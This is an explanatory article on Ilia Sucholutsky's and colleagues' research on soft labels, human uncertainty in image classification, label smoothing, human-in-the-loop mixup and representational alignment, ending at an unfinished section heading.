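# Ilia Sucholutsky's work on human uncertainty and human-in-the-loop supervision

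## Why ask people how sure they are?

Most image classifiers learn from labels. People write down what each picture in a large collection shows, and training adjusts the model until its predictions agree with these labels. Ilia Sucholutsky, a computer scientist at Purdue University, studies how machines learn from people. Much of his work with Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt, Adrian Weller, Thomas Griffiths and others is about whether a model learns more when people can also state how sure they are.

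### What a single label leaves out

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Some are hard to make out at that size. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) shows an airplane and a cat that people name easily, and a boat and a bird that they disagree about. The official labels give each of the four a single class with probability one. The boat is labelled a ship, with no record of whether people hesitated or what else they took it for.

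Single labels also hide which categories people tend to confuse. People most often mix up dogs and cats, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that a network that mistakes a dog for a cat has arguably learned more about the world than one that mistakes it for a truck. Scoring against the label "dog" alone treats both mistakes as equally wrong.

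A hard label assigns an example to a single class. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, the hard label "cat" is (1, 0, 0). A soft label spreads probability over several classes, such as (0.6, 0.4, 0) for a picture that is probably a cat but possibly a dog. Label smoothing also produces numbers between 0 and 1, but without anyone looking at the picture again. It takes the same fraction β from every hard label and shares it equally among all the classes. With ten classes and β = 0.05, the named class gets 0.955 and each of the others gets 0.005, so a picture labeled "deer" is given the same probability of being a ship as of being a dog.

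Cross-entropy measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from a target distribution, and a lower score is better. It is the negative sum, over all classes, of the target probability p times the logarithm of the predicted probability q: −Σ p log q. Here are three invented predictions for the doubtful cat, scored using natural logarithms.

| Prediction (cat, dog, truck) | Against the hard target (1, 0, 0) | Against the soft target (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
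|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 0.60, 0.01, 0.39 | 0.51 | 2.15 |

Against the hard target, the very confident prediction scores best by a wide margin and the other two tie, because only the probability on "cat" enters the sum. Against the soft target, the cat-or-dog prediction scores far better than the others, and the cat-or-truck prediction scores worst. (The best possible score on this soft target is 0.67, since the target itself contains doubt.) Peterson and colleagues argue more generally that the goal of training is a low expected loss on unseen images, and that this expectation runs over every class an image might belong to. Hard labels are therefore the right target only if, for every image, all classes but one have probability zero.

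Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80 percent to its top class on each of a hundred images, about eighty of those answers are correct. People often fail the same test, which is the standing objection to asking them for probabilities.

### Disagreement and doubt

"Human uncertainty" about an image can mean that people disagree with one another, or that each of them is unsure. The two require different ways of collecting labels.

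To measure disagreement, Peterson and colleagues had 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sort 200 CIFAR-10 images each. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds 511,400 judgments on 10,000 images, an average of 51 per image. Each judgment is a hard label, and the share of votes for each class makes up the image's soft label. The team then trained eight kinds of network on the soft labels and on the ordinary hard labels. With soft labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. On a set of images chosen to be remote from CIFAR-10, where a zebra counts as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Soft labels therefore improved the models' top answers less than they improved how the models spread the rest of their probability. The models were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less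 confident when right.

Pooled votes can hide people's doubt. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give the extreme case in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. If every person is 51 percent sure of one class and 49 percent sure of another, they all vote for the first, and the pooled label shows complete certainty. Votes can also split when each person is certain. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, cite the photograph known as The Dress. People disagree about its colours, though each is adamant about what they see. Averaging would hide that certainty even if everyone gave probabilities. A crowd split evenly between two answers, each held with certainty, has the same average, (0.5, 0.5), as a crowd of people who are all torn, so telling them apart requires keeping each person's answer.

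CIFAR-10S, the dataset that Collins and colleagues built, does keep them. Its elicitation, meaning the procedure and interface for obtaining a judgment and the confidence in it, asks each person for

- the most probable class, with a probability;
- optionally the second most probable class, with a probability;
- any classes that the image is definitely not.

If someone answers truck at 70 percent and automobile at 20, the study splits the remaining 10 percent equally among the other classes the person has not ruled out. The study gathered 6,200 such labels from 248 people in the United States, about six per image. It covered 1,000 images, including the 886 with the most scattered votes in CIFAR-10H. The instructions also asked people to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so the numbers may mix a person's own doubt with a forecast of other people's votes.

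Labels from six people who state how sure they are apparently train a network about as well as votes from about fifty people. Collins and colleagues trained networks on 7,000 images, changed the labels on only 900 of them, and scored the results against held-out CIFAR-10H labels. Hard labels gave a cross-entropy of 2.03, the 51-person vote shares 1.33, and the six-person soft labels 1.37. When training drew one person's label at a time instead of using the average, the two human datasets gave 1.29 and 1.28, a difference well within the margin of error.

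They don't save annotator time, though. A CIFAR-10S answer took a median of 32 seconds and a CIFAR-10H vote about 1.8, so six answers took 192 seconds per image, while 51 votes took about 92. The method makes sense where people are scarce, as with medical specialists, but Collins and colleagues say its advantage in total time is unclear. Label smoothing takes no annotator time, yet when evaluated against the CIFAR-10H labels, it beat both human datasets on calibration and on resistance to adversarial attack (small pixel changes designed to fool the model). It did worse on cross-entropy, most clearly on the harder CIFAR-10S images, where it scored 2.67 against 2.36 for the human soft labels.

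Collins and colleagues answer the objection that people are badly calibrated by arguing that a hard label makes matters worse, since it compresses all of a person's doubt into one answer. That seems right, but it is only a partial defense. They also showed each participant two images twice. About 7 percent of people changed their top class, and among the rest the stated probability moved by 6 percent on average. This is evidence that the answers are fairly stable, but not that they are accurate, and the researchers concede that "50%" may mean different things to different people.

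### Three classes from two examples

Sucholutsky, who is not an author of either dataset, came to soft labels by trying to train models on very little data. He defended his thesis, *Learning From Almost No Data*, at the University of Waterloo under the statistician Matthias Schonlau. According to the curriculum vitae on his website, he finished the doctorate in 2021, spent the next three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, where he worked with Griffiths, and moved to New York University in September 2024. It also lists a post at Purdue from August 2026, and Purdue University's *11 New faculty members join Purdue CS*, dated 3 September 2026, names him as an assistant professor.

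*'Less Than One'-Shot Learning* (Sucholutsky and Schonlau, 2020), which came out of Sucholutsky's doctoral work, describes learning from less than one example per class. In its example, an alien zoologist has to catch a unicorn. Nobody has a photograph of one, so people show the alien pictures of a horse and a rhinoceros and explain that a unicorn is something in between, which teaches it three animals from two pictures.

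The mathematical version uses a simple classifier. Each training example is a point in space with a soft label. To classify a new position, the classifier divides each point's label by the point's distance from that position, adds up the results, and picks the class with the largest total. For example, two points might be three units apart, with the first labeled (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the second (0, 0.4, 0.6). Near the first point, the classifier picks class one because that point's label counts most. Near the second, it picks class three. At the midpoint, the two labels count equally and average to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so it picks class two, although that is not the most probable class at either point.

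At distance d from the first point, class one totals 0.6/d and class two totals 0.4/d + 0.4/(3 − d). Class one has the largest total when d is below 1. By symmetry, class three has the largest total when d is above 2, so each class leads on a third of the line between the points. With the hard labels (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), class two would not lead anywhere.

Sucholutsky and Schonlau go on to prove that two points with suitable labels can separate any finite number of classes. The follow-up, *One Line To Rule Them All* (2021), explains that with real data this works only if the classes lie roughly along a line, with one labelled point at each end. The labels also have to be very exact. In the construction behind the proof, the gap between the first point's two most probable classes is 0.2 for three classes, 1/14 for four and 1/285 for ten. A programmer can set that last gap, about a third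 of a percentage point, but a person typing in rough percentages can't, especially if their answers drift by 6 percent between one showing and the next.

The pair had given a similar demonstration in 2019, when they used five synthetic images to train a network to over 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. An algorithm designed both the images and their soft labels. This work shows how much information a soft label can carry. Whether the soft labels people give carry nearly as much has to be tested, and most of Sucholutsky's later work on supervision bears on that question.

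Collins deserves much of the credit for that later work. Sucholutsky led "On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals" (2023), which compares kinds of label, but Collins led its two companion papers of the same year. "Human-in-the-Loop Mixup" studies how people see blended images, and "Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems" studies what happens when the person correcting a model is unsure. Sucholutsky is the fifth of seven authors on the first and the seventh of nine on the second. CIFAR-10S and the early mixup experiments both appear in Collins's Cambridge master's dissertation, *Improving Machine Learning Systems by Eliciting and Incorporating Additional Human Knowledge* (2022), written under Weller and Bhatt.

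### The same problem in test labels

A hard label that misstates what people think causes problems in testing as well as in training, because a model can be marked wrong for answering as most people would. Ying and colleagues, including Collins, Sucholutsky, Weller and Griffiths, checked how often this might happen. They drew 30 items from each of nine benchmarks that test language models on social and commonsense judgment, all with a single correct answer per item, and collected 2,685 judgments from 117 people recruited online. Participants gave each rating on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of choosing an option, and reported their confidence in that rating on a second slider.

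On average, the participants agreed with the official answer 69.7 percent of the time. Agreement reached 88 percent on simple ethical questions and 82 percent on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but only 53 percent on ambiguous stories and 45 percent on judging whether a remark is supportive. One item in this last group reads "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The benchmark labels it unsupportive, but participants put it at 69 out of 100 on the supportive side.

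The second slider was a good idea because a single rating can be ambiguous. Someone who rates a remark at 60 may be unsure, or may be quite sure that it is mildly supportive. Participants often reported high confidence in middling ratings, so a good part of the spread reflects matters of degree rather than doubt. On some items about irony, participants split between the two ends of the scale and were confident on both sides, much as people were with The Dress.

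Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks on subjective matters, where they expected problems, so their figure of 69.7 percent is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. They also exempt fields such as mathematics, where copying human errors would serve no purpose. They describe the 45 percent as below chance, which they set at 50 percent, but they scored that task with three possible answers, and they set chance at 33 percent for their other three-option task. The samples are also small. They work out to about ten judgments per item overall and only four per item for the ambiguous stories, which is enough to cast doubt on an official answer but hardly enough to replace it with the full distribution of human responses, as Ying and colleagues recommend.

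They call a system human-like if its answers, errors and uncertainty resemble those of people. In Sucholutsky's work on labels, "alignment" also mostly means that a model matches human perception and judgment. Representational alignment, a term he uses often, is the degree to which a model and people judge the same things to be similar. Matching people in these ways is narrower than sharing their values. A model could predict exactly how a crowd will divide over a blurred boat, or over whether an act is morally permissible, without those judgments affecting what it does. His lab's summary of its research, *Alignment between human and AI minds*, includes values alongside representations, concepts and perception. But he and his co-authors address values in separate papers, including "Concept alignment as a prerequisite for value alignment" (2023), led by Sunayana Rane.

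## When is a soft label worth its cost?

In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022; conference version 2023), Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues compare hard and soft labels by how much each reveals about which things people see as similar. They assume that every image has a position in a hidden space, where distance represents dissimilarity, and that a model has to recover the order of the distances. They measure information in comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z".

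### Counting comparisons

Each class also has a center in this space, so n images and k classes make n + k points. Any three points allow three comparisons, one with each point as the reference point, so there are 3 × C(n + k, 3) possible comparisons, where C(m, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things out of m.

A hard label reveals two kinds of comparison. It puts the image closer to the center of its own class than to each of the other k − 1 centers, which makes n(k − 1) comparisons for n images. It also puts that center closer to the images in the class than to the images outside it. If the classes are equally common, each has n/k images inside and n − n/k outside. Multiplying these and adding up over k classes gives n²(1 − 1/k), so the total is

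n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k).

A soft label ranks all the classes, assuming no ties. Ranking k classes settles k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or nk(k − 1)/2 over all the images. Each class also has a probability on every image, which ranks the n images by closeness to that class and settles another n(n − 1)/2 pairs per class. The two parts add up to

kn(k + n − 2)/2.

With one example per class, n equals k, and the results are as follows.

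| Images and classes | Possible comparisons | From hard labels | From soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 3,420 | 180 (0.053) | 900 (0.263) |
| 100 and 100 | 3,940,200 | 19,800 (0.005) | 990,000 (0.251) |

As classes are added, the hard-label share, 1/(2n − 1), approaches zero, while the soft-label share, n/(4n − 2), approaches one quarter. When images far outnumber classes, both shares fall at the same rate. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest this may be why pre-training on very large hard-labeled datasets works well.

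Some of the counted comparisons can be false. If two class centers lie at 0 and 2 on a line, the paper's formula for turning distances into soft labels gives an image at −5 a probability of 0.88 for the first class and an image at 1 a probability of 0.5, although the image at 1 is five times closer to the first center. Hard labels have the same problem, since an unusual image can belong to a class and still lie far from its center. The count is still a useful guide. In simulations with 3 to 90 images and classes, Sucholutsky and colleagues had an algorithm reconstruct the similarities from the comparisons alone. A higher share of comparisons generally went with a more accurate reconstruction.

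### Ten times the price

The paper's cost-benefit analysis assumes that a soft label over k classes costs k times as much as a hard label. For ten images in ten classes, hard labels cost 10 units and reveal 180 comparisons, or 18 per unit. Soft labels cost 100 units and reveal 900, or 9 per unit. However many images there are, soft labels over ten classes reveal at most 5.6 times as many comparisons as hard labels on the same images, at ten times the cost.

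Hard labels have a larger advantage when there are more images to label. The same 100 units are enough for hard labels on 100 images, which give 9,900 comparisons, eleven times as many as the ten soft labels. That is only 1.5 percent of the possible comparisons, though, because there are now 110 points to place. The case for soft labels therefore depends on examples being scarce or on performance mattering more than cost. Sucholutsky and colleagues reach a similar view by subtracting the value of better performance from a weighted cost. By this measure, soft labels do about as well as hard labels or better whenever there are few images or few classes. As both numbers grow, soft labels stay ahead if cost has a light weight but fall behind if it has a heavy one. The exact point at which hard labels become the better choice depends strongly on how one values performance.

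The factor of k is also an assumption, and it may be too low. For CIFAR-10S the factor would be ten, but an answer takes almost 18 times as long as a single vote, according to Collins and colleagues' timings.

### Rating only the likeliest classes

A sparse soft label is a compromise between a hard label and a full soft label. The annotator gives probabilities only for the few most relevant classes, and the rest get zero. With ten classes, a hard label shows which class is more likely in 9 of the 45 possible pairs. A sparse label over two classes does so for 17 pairs, almost twice as many, because it compares the two classes with each other and each of them with the other eight. If cost is proportional to the number of classes rated, the sparse label gives 8.5 comparisons per class rated, against 9 for the hard label and 4.5 for the full soft label. In simulations by Sucholutsky and colleagues,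 the right degree of sparsity often beat both extremes by a wide margin. Rating the most likely classes for each image also worked better than rating the same subset of classes for every image.

People may not need to give numbers. Collins and colleagues retrained their networks as if each annotator had only named two classes, splitting the probability equally between them. Cross-entropy on the CIFAR-10H labels was 1.300, compared with 1.281 when they used everything the annotators had provided, a difference within the margin of error. They estimate that naming two classes would take six people a total of 77 seconds per image, which is 40 percent of the time for the full procedure and slightly less than the CIFAR-10H votes took. However, the estimate assumes that every entry in the form takes equally long, and nobody has timed the shorter version. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional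 Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) notes that accurate probabilities are hard to give and proposes adding a single piece of information to each hard label.

### The sweet spot

To test the theory on people, Sucholutsky and colleagues assembled over a million annotations of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Besides CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10S, they used two new collections:

- CIFAR-10DS has over 500,000 judgments, for which people set ten sliders per image to show how well each class matched.
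- CIFAR-10T has over 350,000 ratings of how typical an image is of its official class. The rating becomes the probability of that class, and the other nine share the rest equally.

They also collected 49,500 direct similarity judgments, about five for every pair within two sets of 100 ambiguous images.

The team reconstructed similarities from each kind of label and checked them against these direct judgments. The match improved as labels became softer, up to a "sweet spot", and then worsened. Smoothing the hard labels did not improve it. When the team trained five kinds of network on the labels, cross-entropy followed the same pattern, with CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10S doing best on most test labels. (This curve concerns the softness of labels and is distinct from the U-shaped curve for representational alignment that Sucholutsky described later.)

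The softest labels, from the sliders, were also the noisiest, and they came from a different interface and different people. The fall beyond the sweet spot could therefore be due to error as much as to softness, as the paper acknowledges. A supplementary experiment is more informative because it uses the same slider ratings but varies how many classes are included in each label, except for the 1,000 images with CIFAR-10S labels, which kept those labels. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which these networks had not seen, keeping the top two classes gave a cross-entropy of 0.46, the top four 0.49 and all ten 0.76. Including the classes with low slider ratings apparently made the labels worse for training.

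Extra softness is more useful on unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-Far, a set of 63,895 pictures in which, for example, an ibex counts as a deer, labels using the top four classes scored 1.47, those using the top two scored 1.57, and those using all ten scored 1.60. Across the main experiments, the advantage of soft over hard labels also grew as the test images differed more from the training images. A plausible reason is that a network that has learned what a deer resembles can use that knowledge to classify an ibex.

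### How much smoothing achieves for free

In theory, soft labels help most when data are scarce, so Sucholutsky and colleagues also trained networks on 80 and on 8 images per class and obtained these cross-entropies.

| Training labels | 80 per class | 8 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| CIFAR-10DS sliders | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10S, gaps filled from sliders | 1.69 | 2.12 |
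| Weak label smoothing | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| Strong label smoothing | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10T typicality | 2.10 | 2.25 |

Human labels perform best at both sizes, but strong smoothing achieves about 70 percent of the improvement at 80 images per class and almost 90 percent at 8. The remaining difference at 8 is 0.01, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. None of the networks had learned much at that size either. For comparison, giving every class a probability of 0.1 would score 2.30. The results are therefore weak evidence for paying people for soft labels with so few images per class, which is where the theory recommends them most.

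The typicality ratings did worse than hard labels at both sizes, which shows that human input can make results worse. A low rating shifts probability equally to all nine other classes, but an odd-looking truck may look nothing like a frog.

In later studies with more data, human labels improved more on smoothing. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images. Majority-vote labels gave a cross-entropy of 0.73, smoothing 0.63 and the full vote shares 0.51, so smoothing achieved a little under half of the gain. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tried five strengths of smoothing on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best strength achieved just over half of the gain in matching human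 vote shares.

Human soft labels help a model identify ambiguous items, which smoothing cannot do. Kohli found that the item-by-item correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.49 with hard labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 with human soft labels. The heaviest smoothing beat human labels on the most ambiguous third of the items, but it more than doubled the error on the clearest third. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, smoothing lowered the equivalent correlation from 0.29 to 0.21, while human labels raised it to 0.39. Human soft labels are therefore most worth paying for when the model is used to select cases to refer to a person. They matter much less for top-choice accuracy. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found no significant change in accuracy on 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to include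 many ambiguous ones, although the match to human votes improved by about a third.

### More votes or more images?

None of these comparisons uses equal annotation budgets. A fair test would compare soft labels with hard labels on a larger set of images, with equal annotator time for both. Recent work comes close to this and mostly favors labeling more items over collecting more labels per item. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how well the votes already cast on a line of dialogue predict another annotator's choice of emotion. In three datasets, the second vote improved the prediction only 32 to 38 percent as much as the first. This favors collecting the next vote on a new item, though the study did not measure how well a classifier trained on such votes performs. In text search, *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026)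 reports better rankings from labeling more queries than from labeling more relevant passages per query, with the total number of positive labels fixed. Those labels don't record annotators' uncertainty, so the result is only loosely comparable.

If the set of items is fixed, a few votes per item give much of the benefit of many. Kohli found that three annotators per item gave 81 percent of the improvement in matching vote shares that 100 gave, and ten gave 91 percent. Learning which items are ambiguous took more annotators. Three gave 51 percent of the improvement that 100 gave, ten gave 74 percent and twenty gave 89 percent. Kohli says it is still an open question how best to divide a budget between items and annotators.

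With few votes per image, training on the individual votes also seems better than averaging them. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh had ten votes per image, training on the average gave a cross-entropy of 0.58, and cycling through the votes as hard labels gave 0.54. Cycling did better in all twelve of their comparisons, but each had only five runs per method, too few for any of them to pass a correction for multiple testing.

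### Asking a language model instead

Soft labels would cost almost nothing if models could predict how people's votes will divide, but so far models do this only roughly. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four small language models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the models were 0.45 to 0.59 away from the human votes. A much smaller model trained on human labels for the same task was 0.30 away, and its uncertainty followed human disagreement about twice as closely, but it first needed a large human-labeled dataset.

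Asking a model for probabilities directly is better than keeping only its top answer. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three other models for probabilities on news sentences and online comments, and these were closer to the human votes than the top answers were in all six comparisons. They then used the models' output in place of missing human labels in a statistical analysis, with a small human sample to correct it. Keeping the probabilities reduced the error by 3 to 21 percent with a simple correction, but only by 0.6 to 4 percent when the correction was learned from the human labels.

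Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, pooled the votes of 32 language models and compared them with the human votes in ChaosNLI. On its three tasks, the panel matched the human distribution about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human votes per item would. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than four human votes per item, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Going by Kohli's figures, three human votes per item are quite useful for training, but a panel that matches the human distribution equally well may be less useful. The errors in a few human votes are largely random and tend to cancel out over thousands of items, whereas a classifier would learn the errors that the models share.

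## Do people see blended images the way mixup labels them?

Some training methods produce soft labels without asking anyone. In *mixup* (2017), Zhang, Cisse and colleagues proposed training networks on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion:

blended image = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

blended label = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the pixel values of the two images, yᵢ and yⱼ are their hard labels, and λ is the mixing coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that the training program draws at random. Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image shows a cat, and the second shows a truck. A pixel with a value of 200 in the cat image and 100 in the truck image gets 170 in the blend, and the label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck.

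Mixup is meant to make a network's predictions change gradually from one class to another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the error rate of one standard network from 5.6 to 4.2 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 25.6 to 21.1 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes. But the label records only how the program made the image, and someone looking at an even blend of a bird and a cat may see just a bird.

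In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022; conference version 2023), Collins, Bhatt and colleagues checked how well these labels match what people see. They gave images and labels separate mixing coefficients, which standard mixup keeps equal, so that they could fix one and ask people for the other. (The author list on an earlier workshop poster does not include Sucholutsky, so he apparently joined the project after it had begun.)

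### Three ways of asking

The team ran three studies on blends of CIFAR-10 images, with 159 people in total. In the first, 70 people who knew the two classes picked the blend that best matched a 50/50 label. They chose from eleven blends, with the image coefficient running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Some used two keys to step through the blends in order. Others saw all eleven at once in shuffled order, so they couldn't find the middle by counting.

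On average, people chose blends close to the true midpoint, but many individuals did not. For 101 of the 249 image pairs, the choices were off by at least 0.15 in at least one interface, and for nine pairs they were off by that much in every interface. That count of 101 probably overstates the mismatch, because few people judged each pair. Each person judged 30 pairs, so each pair had about five judges in the ordered display and three in the shuffled one. With three people, choices of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 are enough to put a pair on the list. People's choices also moved by a median of 0.1 when they saw the same pair again.

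In the second study, 81 people judged 2,070 blends, 46 for each of the 45 possible pairs of classes. For each judgment, they saw a blend and the names of its two classes, then used one slider to estimate the proportions of the two classes and another to rate confidence. On both sliders, they had to predict what other participants would answer, so the confidence ratings are predictions of how confident other people would be.

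The median answer for even blends was again close to 0.5. The answers followed a roughly S-shaped curve, changing slowly near the pure images and quickly around the middle. Psychologists have found similar curves for vowels, faces and 3D shapes. But some blends were rated far from the curve. People rated one even blend of a bird and a cat as 99 percent bird, and an even blend of an automobile and a bird as 87 percent automobile. They rated a blend that was 25 percent dog and 75 percent airplane as 42 percent dog, but on an S-shaped curve the rating would be below 25 percent.

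People's average confidence was 0.79 for blends that were 90 percent one class, 0.72 for those that were 75 percent one class, and 0.63 for even blends. Confidence was also lower when CIFAR-10H annotators disagreed about both original images. This disagreement did not significantly affect how far people's estimates were from the true proportions, so it remains unclear which blends people will see differently from their labels.

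Individuals were fairly consistent in this study. When they saw a blend again, their estimate changed by a median of 0.03 and their confidence by 0.05. The curves for particular pairs of classes are much less reliable. Most blends had only two or three judges, and each point on a curve depends on about ten blends of very small, blurry pictures. On parts of some curves, people reported less of a class when the blend contained more of it.

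The first two studies named the classes in advance, so participants could not say that a blend looked like something else. In the third, eight people gave full soft labels for 100 blends, knowing that each was a blend but not which classes were in it. Their labels put 38.3 percent of the probability on classes not in the blend, though they partly followed the mixing coefficient, with a correlation of 0.52. The study is tiny, with two people per image, and its procedure assigns some probability to classes that people neither named nor ruled out. Still, the 38.3 percent figure is hard to reconcile with mixup's labels, which never include more than two classes.

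### Training on the answers

Collins and colleagues released the judgments as the H-Mix dataset and the interfaces as the HILL MixE Suite. They trained two kinds of network on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images plus the 2,070 blends, varying only the labels on the blends. They tested the networks on 3,000 other images with CIFAR-10H labels. Lower is better in both columns, and the margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

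| Labels on the blends | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No blends used | 2.02 ± 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Random | 2.11 ± 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Equal probability for all classes | 2.16 ± 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Mixup | 1.65 ± 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Human relabels | 1.78 ± 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Human relabels softened by confidence | 1.48 ± 0.06 | 0.19 |

Replacing the mixup proportions with people's average estimates made cross-entropy somewhat worse, although the intervals overlap. Softening the same estimates by confidence gave the best result in both columns. Using each person's softened label separately gave 1.44 instead of 1.48, a difference within the margin of error.

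The softening rule converts a confidence c into the amount 50 × 0.0001^c. The paper calls the method additive smoothing, which normally means adding this amount to every class and then rescaling the label to sum to 1. At 0.63, the average confidence for even blends, the amount is about 0.15. Adding this to a 50/50 label gives 0.65 for each of its two classes and 0.15 for each of the other eight, about 2.5 in total. Rescaling reduces these values to about 0.26 and 0.06.

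This is label smoothing whose strength depends on human confidence. The share of the label spread equally over the ten classes is 5 percent at a confidence of 1, 26 percent at 0.79, and 60 percent at 0.63.

### Confidence or just softness?

Collins and colleagues see these results as evidence that human confidence is a valuable training signal. The experiment can't establish this, because the softened labels contain information from people but are also much softer than the mixup labels. A fair test would soften the mixup labels by the same average amount without human input. Another would keep the human relabels but shuffle the confidence ratings among the blends. The paper has neither control, and the labels with equal probability for all classes are no substitute because they contain no information about what is in the image.

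There is good reason to suspect that much of the improvement came from softening the labels. The team tuned the amount of softening by testing thirty combinations of values on held-out images and choosing 50 and 0.0001, but did not tune the mixup labels this way. The networks were also already overconfident, and even random labels on the blends reduced calibration error from 0.28 to 0.24, as much as the human relabels did.

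The third study suggests that softening may also help by giving some probability to classes outside the blend, which two-class labels leave out. At average confidence, the rule gives those classes 48 percent of the probability for even blends and 32 percent for 75-to-25 blends. The eight people gave them roughly as much when they were free to name any class. A fixed amount of smoothing would also restore much of this probability.

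Kohli similarly criticizes earlier soft-label studies, including the CIFAR-10S paper, for not comparing human labels with a systematic range of smoothing strengths. In the original mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues did include a control of this kind, training a network on blended images with smoothed labels instead of blended ones. At the best settings for each method, the error was 5.18 percent with ordinary training, 4.98 percent with this control and 4.24 percent with mixup. Most of mixup's benefit therefore came from matching the label to the blend.

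Mixup also normally makes new blends throughout training, so using a fixed set of 2,070 is artificial. For a full-scale test, Collins and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to people's answers for each pair of classes and used it to set the label coefficient for every new blend. Cross-entropy was 1.16 with the human curves and 1.15 with ordinary mixup, and calibration error was 0.10 for both. The scores for resistance to adversarial attack were 7.32 and 7.46, each with a margin of more than 2, so they are no evidence of a difference, although the team reports that the human curves improved resistance.

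The curves used only people's estimates and left out their confidence, which had seemed to be the useful part. Whether confidence helps at full scale is still untested. Ordinary mixup at full scale (1.15) also did far better than the best human labels on the fixed set (1.44), and it needs no annotators.

### The U-shaped relation

To explain why labels closer to human perception would make a network worse, Collins and colleagues tentatively point to a result from Sucholutsky's other work. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that models are best at learning new classes from a few examples when their representational alignment with people is high or low, and worst when it is in between.

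Their theory involves a teacher who describes a new object to a student through comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z". If the two disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, the student misreads that share of the messages. Each message then carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With no disagreement this is a full bit. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.53, so the student needs almost twice as many messages, and at 0.5 it is zero. At 0.9 it is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most of the comparisons are reversed can reverse them back. Plotted against alignment, performance therefore follows a U, with its lowest point at 50 percent agreement.

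Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgments. The models most aligned with those judgments were the best at learning from few examples, and the least aligned tended to beat those in the middle. The pattern was similar on natural photographs that most classifiers get wrong. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models classified 60 percent of these correctly, the five closest to average alignment 10 percent, and the five least aligned 31 percent. Alignment accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in learning from one example per class. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people had judged for similarity.

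The evidence for the left side of the U is less convincing than the evidence for the right. In the theory, the left side consists of models that disagree with people more often than chance. But the experiments measured each model's distance from the average model, which need not agree with people exactly half the time. The least aligned models may also have other things in common. For example, all the BEiT models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. The evidence that high alignment helps is more direct. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports better few-shot learning in models fine-tuned to match human similarity judgments.

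The U-shape is a speculative explanation of the H-Mix result. Collins and colleagues did not measure whether relabeling changed the networks' alignment, let alone whether it moved them into the middle of the U. There are simpler explanations. The difference may be chance, and averages over two or three people are noisy. The S-shaped curve tends to make labels harder. A label of 99 percent bird on an even blend is almost a hard label, and training on many like it could make a network more overconfident. That would also explain why softening the labels helped.

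### Human labels for other synthetic images

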